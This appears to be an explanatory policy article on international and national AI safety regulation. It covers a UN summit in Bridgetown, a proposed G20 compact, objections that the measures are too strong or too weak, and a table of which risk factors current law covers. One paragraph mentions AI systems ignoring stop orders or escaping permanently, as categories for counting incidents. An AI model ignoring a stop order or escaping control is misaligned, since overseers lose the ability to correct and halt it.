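On 23 November 2026, the United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards and called for an international framework with credible, independent oversight, though not for every country to adopt the same rules. His more practical suggestions were comparable safety assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI systems in their own conditions. A UN-supported network for this kind of training now has 27 centres, and Guterres has proposed a fund for such work.

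Common terms matter because governments cannot compare incident statistics if one counts any ignored stop order as a loss of control and another counts only a permanent escape. But shared terms do not limit what anyone builds, and WAM's account records proposals rather than commitments from the countries present.

Britain wants a "Manchester compact" on AI at the November 2027 summit of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will then lead. Burnham named four guardrails, according to WSOC-TV: people must be able to control AI and step in if it goes wrong, developers must be open with governments and the public, independent experts must have oversight, and malicious users must not get access to the technology. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could cover almost all frontier developers.

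G20 leaders adopt declarations by consensus, so a compact would also need the agreement of Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The leaders cannot enforce their declarations, so a compact would matter most if each government promised something others could check, such as a national law on incident reporting by a fixed date. Four principles without such promises would probably change little.

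### Objections from opposite sides

Some critics consider these measures too strong. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator, whose officials would hold a kill switch with nobody controlling them. He also expects rules suited to companies with many lawyers to let established developers shut everyone else out.

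Limits on the regulator would address the first complaint. A law could require the regulator to publish its reasons, meet a deadline for each decision and allow a quick appeal to a court, with a short emergency order for urgent cases. The Cato Institute adds that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and also plans to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice. Giving safety decisions to an agency with no power over the content of AI output would make it harder for politicians to mix safety regulation with control of that content.

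The complaint that established companies use strict rules to exclude rivals applies less well to SB 53 and the failed Utah bill, which place their heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and so exempt most start-ups from those duties. Anthropic's lobbying does not fit the complaint well either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who supports many of Amodei's proposals, wrote that the only federal bill the company had backed would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A company trying to exclude rivals would be unlikely to ask for weak rules, so his account is better evidence that an established company wants light regulation for itself.

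Lost innovation is a real cost, but its size depends on the measure. If the next model would bring society €10 billion of benefits a year, a waiting period that delays it by 45 days would cost about €1.2 billion, while reporting an incident would delay nothing. Patients waiting for a new drug have more reason to object to a broad pause than to an audit.

Other critics think the measures are far too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so officials could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. A ban would not require regulators to judge each model, but they would still have to decide which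 systems count as superintelligent, and verification and rival states would be bigger problems than under a 90-day wait.

### Which factor existing law covers least

Existing law covers rapid progress least. No law discussed here makes a developer wait before training or using a more capable model, and under the EU's Code developers judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Dependence is covered second least, because the strictest rules apply only to finance. In the table, "partial law" means binding rules exist but leave much to the developer or cover only some cases, and a dash means the measure does little about that factor.

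| Measure | Rapid progress | Opacity | Commercial pressure | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and capability thresholds | Partial law | Partial law | – | – |
| Waiting periods and common limits | Proposal | – | Proposal | – |
| Disclosure and incident reports | – | Law | – | – |
| Independent audits and embedded evaluators | – | Partial law | – | – |
| Fines and liability | – | – | Law | – |
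| Compulsory insurance | – | – | Proposal | – |
| Whistleblower protection | – | Law | Law | – |
| Exit plans and rules for critical suppliers | – | – | – | Law, mainly in finance |
| Trained staff who can work without AI | – | – | – | Proposal |
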